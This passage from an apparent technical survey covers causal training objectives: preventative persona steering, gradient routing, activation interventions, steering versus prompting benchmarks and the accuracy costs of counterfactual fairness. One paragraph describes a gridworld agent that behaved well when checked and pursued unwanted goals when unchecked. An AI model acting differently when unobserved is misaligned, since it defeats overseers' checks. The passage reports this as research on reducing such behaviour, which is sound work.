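A simplified example shows why this can work. Let w be how much of the trait the model has and ε how much the vector adds, and suppose the training data require a total of 1. With the vector in place, training minimises (w + ε − 1)². Suppose w starts at 0. If ε is 0, w rises to 1. If ε is 1, the vector already supplies the full amount, so w stays at 0. If ε is 2, w falls to −1 to offset the excess. Training with the vector can also remove a trait the model already has. If w starts at 1 and ε is 1, w falls to 0.

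Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found this reversal in real training. Training on malicious responses pushed a Qwen model's activations further along the "evil" direction without the vector, and back with it. Forcing the gradient's component along this direction to have one sign made the model learn more of the trait, and forcing the opposite sign made it learn less, as expected. Removing the component weakened the vector's protection but didn't eliminate it, so this component can't be the whole explanation.

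After training on the most malicious data, the model's "evil" score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 91.7 without the vector and 33.3 with it. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection. To test for side effects, Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious responses in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective method should let the model learn. The model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals without the vector and 50.8% with it. Stronger steering blocked nearly all the malice but also the capitals.

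Preventative steering can affect a model's safety more than the trait it targets. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data containing made-up facts and added a vector for making things up. At the highest strength, the models still scored 70% or more on this trait. But the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests fell from 61% to 22% in a Llama model and from 91% to 6% in the largest Qwen model. The fine-tuning data had probably weakened the models' refusals, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the vector mostly counteracted this.

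The same method with a vector for flattery had smaller and less desirable effects. The Llama model's rate of harmful compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. In the largest Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, while another benchmark showed a small improvement. Scores for general knowledge and coherence did not fall noticeably, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the changes. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

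Riché and colleagues replace the vector with a removable set of weights that they trained to produce the unwanted trait. Averaged over their nine tests, this suppressed the unwanted trait more than preventative steering did. However, the simplest version also kept less of the desired trait, and the margins of error were wide.

### Keeping chosen knowledge in chosen weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls where a network stores what it learns. The network runs normally on every example and the loss function stays the same, but for chosen examples the method blocks the gradient to most of the network, so only a chosen region learns from them.

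In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters from scratch. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the training signal flow back through only one of the numbers passed between layers 6 and 18. After training, that number was linked most strongly to "California", followed by related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though they had applied the restriction only to "California". Raising the number made the model write about California.

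Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related words *absorption*. They argue that once a region has learned something useful, it also helps to predict related text, so training does less to teach the same thing to the rest of the network. This makes the method attractive when labels are incomplete. In a small model trained on children's stories, they routed some of the stories about forests and trees to extra neurons and then deleted those neurons. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this reduced the model's ability to predict such stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. However, the model also got worse at predicting other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data they routed.

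They also tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 700 million parameters by routing 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the region at first raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). After a short repair on general text and some retraining on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on general text. The knowledge had become harder to recover, but the deletion was far from clean.

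In their last experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent that could tell when someone was checking its behaviour. It moved around a small grid and could end on a diamond, which the designers wanted, or a ghost. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts when someone was checking and to head for nearby ghosts when no one was. The researchers then routed each checked episode to one of two modules, depending on whether the agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and afterwards used only the diamond module. With checks on 5% of the squares, this did about as well as the other methods did with checks on six times as many. The setting is very simple, though, and the method needs the remaining module to behave sensibly by itself. The researchers also report that results depend heavily on which data they route, where they route it, and how strongly.

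### Control without retraining

A developer may be able to get similar control from a finished model. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis not only search a frozen model for directions where their rule for swaps holds, but also train a controller that can write a requested answer into those directions without a source prompt:

total loss = error after swaps + λ · error after requests

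The controller compares the requested probabilities with the model's current ones. If they match, it makes no edit. Otherwise, the size of the edit grows with the gap in log-odds. Muratore and Mathis cap the edit near the upper end of the changes that real swaps produce, which keeps it much closer to the natural range than the function vectors were.

In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the method produced the requested answer for 94.8% of new multiple-choice requests. Distributed alignment search, which also learns its directions from swaps, reached 81.7% with the same kind of controller, and random directions reached 34.2%. Training the directions for swaps and requests together raised the success rate for requests by about 8 percentage points and lowered it for swaps by about 2.

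Editing worked much less well on addition. The edited variable was whether the units digits produce a carry, as in 47 + 28, where the answer is 75 with the carry and 65 without. The model gave the requested sum only 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The edit often pushed the model towards a third number, leaving only 29% of its probability on the two allowed sums. Another version of the loss, which rewards keeping probability on those two sums, raised the success rate to 75.0%.

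These tests mostly check whether the output changes as requested. In the multiple-choice task, the edit comes at the last token before the answer, so asking for "the fourth option" is not very different from asking for a particular letter. A further test with swaps gives some evidence about whether the edited value represents a position. Directions learned with one set of letters worked perfectly with lowercase letters. But when the options in the edited question were labelled with digits, the answer moved to the intended position less than half the time, although the model got 95% of such questions right. The model must also use some other mechanism when the labels are digits.

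### Steering against simply asking

The easiest way to control a language model is to put an instruction in the prompt. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) rates the common steering methods above prompting for reliability and for avoiding unintended changes, partly because prompts are sensitive to wording. Steering methods compare less favourably with prompting in two benchmarks from 2026.

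*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting with several kinds of steering on three models. The table gives the scores (in %) for prompting and for the best steering method in each case, which slightly favors steering because the best method varied.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, prompt / steering | Llama-3.1-8B, prompt / steering | Gemma-2-9B, prompt / steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a rule about the form of the answer | 95.6 / 39.3 | 90.9 / 28.0 | 89.9 / 34.0 |
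| Choose correctly whether to use a tool, then use it | 24.5 / 18.3 | 20.8 / 4.0 | 45.3 / 26.5 |
| Complete a longer task with tools | 9.5 / 10.5 | 4.7 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Solve mathematics problems (MATH500) | 79.3 / 84.3 | 52.1 / 51.8 | 47.9 / 51.1 |
| Judge whether an agent's action is safe | 46.9 / 48.3 | 51.1 / 46.1 | 48.9 / 51.1 |

Steering was sometimes slightly better than prompting on longer tasks, mathematics and safety judgements, but the gains in mathematics did not reliably carry over to other problem sets. Prompting was much better at getting models to follow rules about form. Steering could often make a model write in lowercase, but no steering method got one to end its answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!"

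Steering also tended to worsen performance on the task when it had a strong effect. Cai and colleagues tried to shorten the models' mathematical reasoning. In Llama, a prompt shortened it by 30% and lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 47.2%. The strongest steering method shortened it by 23% and lowered accuracy to 33.8%.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, found that the gap between steering and prompting depends on how specific the request is. A general request might be to express independence, a narrower one to describe decisions as one's own, and the most specific to include the word "self-authored". They scored each answer from 0 to 4 based on whether it expressed the target, followed the user's instruction and read well. On general requests to a Gemma model, the best steering method scored 2.94, about the same as prompting. On the most specific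 requests, the best steering method fell to 1.72 and simpler ones fell almost to 0, while prompting stayed at about 3.

The comparison favors prompting, because developers train these models extensively to follow written instructions and rarely train them to respond to edits of their activations. Neither benchmark includes a model that has had such training. Running the same tests on a model trained to respond to edits, and on an otherwise identical copy, would show how much of prompting's lead comes from this difference in training. There are also some kinds of control that prompts can't provide. An instruction not to discuss virology leaves the knowledge in the model, where a cleverly worded request may still elicit it, and an instruction to be honest provides no way to correct a value the model has miscalculated.

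## What do causal objectives cost?

Ordinary training aims for the lowest possible error on the training examples, so adding a causal objective can raise that error but not lower it. On new data, the objective lowers accuracy if it stops the model from using a feature that still helps predict the answer. It can raise accuracy if that feature's link to the answer has changed, or if the objective supplies structure that the training data lack.

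### The price of ignoring a useful feature

In the X1–Y–X2 example, X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. Take the predictor (1 − w)·X1 + w·X2 with the earlier penalty on the effect of X2, here λw². The prediction error is (1 − w)·U − w·V, and training minimises

(1 − w)² + w² + λw²

which gives w = 1/(2 + λ). If the link from Y to X2 then reverses, the error becomes 1 + 2w + 6w².

| λ | w | Training error | Error after the link reverses | Chance of reversal at which this λ is best |
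|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.64 | 21% |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.26 | 33% |
| very large | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% or more |

The first increases in λ give more protection than later ones for the same rise in training error. Raising λ from 0 to 3 adds 0.18 to the training error and removes 1.86 from the error after a reversal. Going from λ = 8 to a complete ban on X2 also adds 0.18 to the training error but removes only 0.26 from the error after a reversal.

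Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, found the same trade-off in a simulation where neural networks and two kinds of tree-based model predicted lung cancer from smoking, diet and lung volume. Lung volume is a consequence rather than a cause, and including it distorts the estimated effect of smoking. On new data from the same simulated population, models with all three features did slightly better than models with only smoking and diet. The models with only smoking and diet did better in a simulated clinical trial that controlled lung volume and patients' finances.

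### Choosing λ without data from the new conditions

The last column of the table comes from minimising the average of the two errors, weighted by the chance p that the link reverses. The best penalty weight is λ = 8p/(1 − 2p) for p below one half. Choosing λ therefore requires a guess about how likely the link is to change, and the training data contain no information about that. A developer who tunes λ on held-out data from the same source will always choose 0 here, because every larger value gives a higher error.

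The best λ also depends on the kind of change. λ = 3 is best when there is a 21% chance that X2 reverses, or a 43% chance that it turns into pure noise of the same variance.

Too large a penalty can ruin a network that has no clean feature to fall back on. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI sentence pairs with a penalty against relying on negation words, which often accompany contradictions. A suitable penalty weight λ greatly improved accuracy on the group of pairs where the model did worst, while barely reducing overall accuracy. When λ was too large, the model gave the same answer to every pair, and its accuracy on the worst group fell to zero.

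A developer can hold out one environment, or edit the spurious feature in some test inputs and count how many predictions change. These checks can rule out bad values of λ, but the developer still can't predict how large the next shift will be. Choosing other settings is similarly difficult. Pichler and Hartig tried 1,000 combinations of settings for each of four kinds of model and found that the best ones for prediction differed from the best ones for estimating a feature's causal effect. The difference was small, which is fortunate because in practice a developer can tune only for prediction.

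### When extra structure raises accuracy

Correct causal knowledge can replace data. Suppose Y = X1 + noise, X2 is irrelevant, and X1, X2 and the noise are independent with variance 1. If we fit a linear predictor to 10 examples, its expected error on new data is 1.29 when it uses both inputs and 1.13 when it uses only X1. With 1,000 examples, the two errors are 1.002 and 1.001, so knowing that X2 is irrelevant barely helps.

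The largest gain from supplied structure was in Geiger and colleagues' digit task, where interchange intervention training with typed swaps raised test accuracy from 0% to 94%.

Kancheti and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a car's fuel economy is above average, constraining it so that greater weight, horsepower or engine size would lower the prediction. With a little noise added to the test inputs, the constrained network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one (84.8% against 86.1%). With much more noise, it was more accurate (79.7% against 68.4%). However, the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 79 cars, so even the larger gap would be a difference of nine cars.

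Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, tested how much of the benefit depends on knowing the direction of each causal link. They generated synthetic chest X-rays to train a classifier for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. In one version of the training data, 80% of the men were healthy and 80% of the women had the disease, and the synthetic images corrected this imbalance. One generator followed a causal graph of age, disease and lung volume. Another used the same links without directions, so changing any variable could change all those associated with it. The table gives the classifier's ranking score, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

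| Training images | All labels available | 1% of labels available |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 86.4 | 75.6 |
| Plus new images, links without directions | 87.4 | 81.8 |
| Plus new images, causal graph | 87.3 | 81.5 |

The graph helped mainly when labels were scarce, and the direction of its edges added almost nothing. Across all the conditions tested, the causal generator outperformed the undirected one by less than 0.2 points on average.

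Directions did matter for fairness between age groups. When the undirected generator made a patient healthy, it also tended to make the patient younger, which exaggerated the existing link between age and disease. On X-rays from a different dataset, the gap in ranking score between the best and worst age groups was 8.7 points without synthetic images, 7.0 with the undirected generator's images, and 5.2 with the causal generator's.

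### When the causal assumption is wrong

Suppose X1 and X2 both cause Y, with Y = X1 + X2 + noise, where the three terms are independent and each has variance 1. The best predictor has a mean squared error of 1. A developer who wrongly believes that X2 is spurious and excludes it raises the error to 2, and even a penalty with λ = 3 raises it to 1.56. Excluding X2 also makes the model less robust. If the variance of X2 later rises to 4, the error without X2 grows to 5, while the full model's error stays at 1.

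A researcher can't detect the mistake from the loss of accuracy, because excluding X2 also doubles the training error in the original example, where X2 really is spurious.

A few experiments have used wrong causal models on purpose. Ibrahim and colleagues built artificial images of digits with a known causal graph, then reversed the graph's arrows in the generator. With the right graph, the causal generator was the best of three methods or statistically tied with the best. With the arrows reversed, it matched the worse of the other two methods every time. We should expect this, because a reversed graph makes the generator change a variable's causes instead of its effects.

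Leaving a link undecided is safer than guessing its direction. *Use What You Know* (2026) studies models that estimate causal effects from data plus whatever part of the causal graph the user supplies. Supplying some links in the wrong direction reduced performance quickly and substantially, while withholding the same links reduced it only gradually.

Leaving a real link out of the graph also seems to be worse than adding a false one. *Neural Bayesian Network Understudy* (2022) describes networks that learned from correct data but took their independence rules from a graph with one link added or removed. Removing a link made the results less stable, because the networks then had to treat related variables as independent. Adding one seemed to do no harm. The test used ten altered versions of one small graph, so it is only suggestive. The reasoning should still apply more widely, because a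 network can learn that a false link has no effect but can't learn to use a link that its graph leaves out.

Kancheti and colleagues' method can control a feature's direct effect without a graph of the inputs, but to control its total effect, an expert must know the equations by which the feature changes other inputs. On artificial data about wine grapes, where those equations were known, accuracy fell from 82.95% to 82.60% when the method controlled direct effects and to 82.10% when it controlled total effects. Both drops were small, so the main added difficulty in controlling total effects is knowing the equations.

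### The accuracy cost of counterfactual fairness

Sometimes a developer forbids a feature because using it would be unfair, even if it will always be informative. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let A be the protected attribute, such as race, X the person's other recorded features, U the background factors that A does not affect, and Ŷ the prediction. The definition requires, for every y and every other group a′:

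P( Ŷ under A ← a equals y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ under A ← a′ equals y | X = x, A = a )

Changing the protected attribute A also changes whatever A causes, so removing A from the inputs is not enough. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that predicts accidents from whether someone drives a red car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one racial group, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose the preference for red cars is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else, the two groups are equally large, and U is aggressiveness, with variance 1. Accident risk equals U. A model that uses only X predicts 0.8·X plus a constant, so it rates the same driver 0.8 higher if A is 1 instead of 0, and its error is 0.2. A model that uses both X and A can compute X − A = U, which is perfectly fair and has no error.

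Fairness costs nothing here because the group has no effect on the outcome. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove what it costs in general. Their proof assumes that A and U are independent and that U can be worked out exactly from X and A. If p is the share of people in one group, the smallest possible increase in squared error is

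p(1 − p) · average over U of (difference between the groups' expected outcomes at the same U)²

For classifiers, the minimum increase in the usual cross-entropy loss is the amount of information that A gives about Y once U is known.

The best fair predictor averages the best unfair predictions for a person and for their counterfactual version, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose that students with the same background factors average 6 in one group and 4 in the other. If the groups are equally large, the fair prediction is 5 for everyone and the mean squared error rises by ½ · ½ · 2² = 1. If 90% of students are in the higher-scoring group, the fair prediction is 5.8 and the error rises by only 0.36. But predictions are then too low by 0.2 on average for the majority and too high by 1.8 on average for the minority, so a small increase in overall error can hide a large increase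 for a small group.

Kusner and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy on records of 21,790 law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam, race and sex. They believed that race and sex affect both the earlier grades and the exam scores, so they could not use any recorded feature without letting race or sex influence the prediction. They therefore had to estimate an unrecorded factor that also affects those grades and scores.

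| What the predictor uses | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| All except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Earlier grades and exam score after subtracting the estimated effects of race and sex | 0.918 |
| An estimate of the student's underlying knowledge | 0.929 |

The last two predictors are fair if the causal model behind them is right. Subtracting the effects of race and sex gives a lower error but requires the stronger assumption that each score is the sum of those effects and an independent remainder. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations generally can't be falsified, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. A developer can therefore lose less accuracy by assuming more, but can't check whether the assumption is true.

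If the counterfactuals are only estimates, the predictor loses fairness too. Zhou and colleagues prove that if each estimated counterfactual is within distance ε of the true one, and the prediction changes by at most L per unit of distance, the remaining unfairness is at most L·ε. In their simulations, larger errors in the counterfactuals made every method they tested less fair and usually less accurate. They could measure this only because they generated the data themselves.

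All these losses in accuracy are measured against recorded outcomes, which may be biased. Arrest records, for example, partly reflect where the police patrol. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) proves that, for certain kinds of bias in how examples entered the training data, the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate predictor in the unbiased population, so the apparent loss disappears. The paper finds no such simple conditions when the labels contain errors, as arrest records do.

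### Computing and labelling

Most causal objectives require extra runs of the network. Interchange intervention training needs two runs for each swap, so an update that also includes the ordinary task loss can take three runs instead of one.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) gives a rough idea of the extra training time. It reports timings for a penalty that isn't causal but also adds one batch of runs to each update. With the penalty, a pass through the training data took 9.75 seconds instead of 6.14 on small images, and each update took about 0.90 seconds instead of 0.44 when fine-tuning a larger model. A causal objective that needs only one extra batch should therefore take at most about twice as long as ordinary training.

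Some methods need longer training or more computation when making predictions. Pichler and Hartig found that networks needed far more training steps to separate the effects of two strongly correlated inputs than to predict reasonably well, so a developer who stops training when the prediction error levels off may stop too early. Zhou and colleagues' averaging method needs no retraining, but for every prediction it generates a counterfactual and runs the model twice.

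Producing counterfactuals can cost more than computing with them. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision, so their 1,700 edited training reviews cost about $1,100. At that rate, a million would cost $650,000. Generated counterfactuals are cheaper but need checking. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried to change only lung size in an X-ray with their causal generator, the disease status also changed about 31% of the time. When few labels were available, their edited images were also less varied than entirely new ones, because each edit starts from an existing image.

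### Measured costs of the main methods

The rows below measure different things, so they can't rank the methods. Several of the same experiments also found benefits elsewhere.

| Method | Source | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited examples | Kaushik and colleagues | BERT's accuracy on original film reviews, 3,400 training reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Effects specified by an expert | Kancheti and colleagues | Accuracy on Boston house prices | 88.2% | 85.3% |
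| Invariant risk minimisation | Arjovsky and colleagues | Accuracy in the training environments, Colored MNIST | 87.4% | 70.8% |
| Interchange intervention training | Geiger and colleagues | Training items for the sentence-pair task | 50,000 examples | 1 million pairs of examples |
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | Koh and colleagues | Wrong answers on bird species | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Counterfactual fairness | Kusner and colleagues | Error in predicting law school grades | 0.873 | 0.918 |
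| Reward model trained on edited answers (Crome) | Srivastava and colleagues | Size of the training set | 1 | about 3.5 times |
| Training for counterfactual explanations | Altmeyer and colleagues | Searches that found an explanation, credit card data | 100% | 72% |
| Counterfactual simulation training | Hase and Potts | Task accuracy | baseline | usually 1 to 2 points lower |
| Preventative steering | Grant, Gillioz and colleagues | Text in capitals after training on a harmless habit of writing in capitals | 99.4% | 50.8% |
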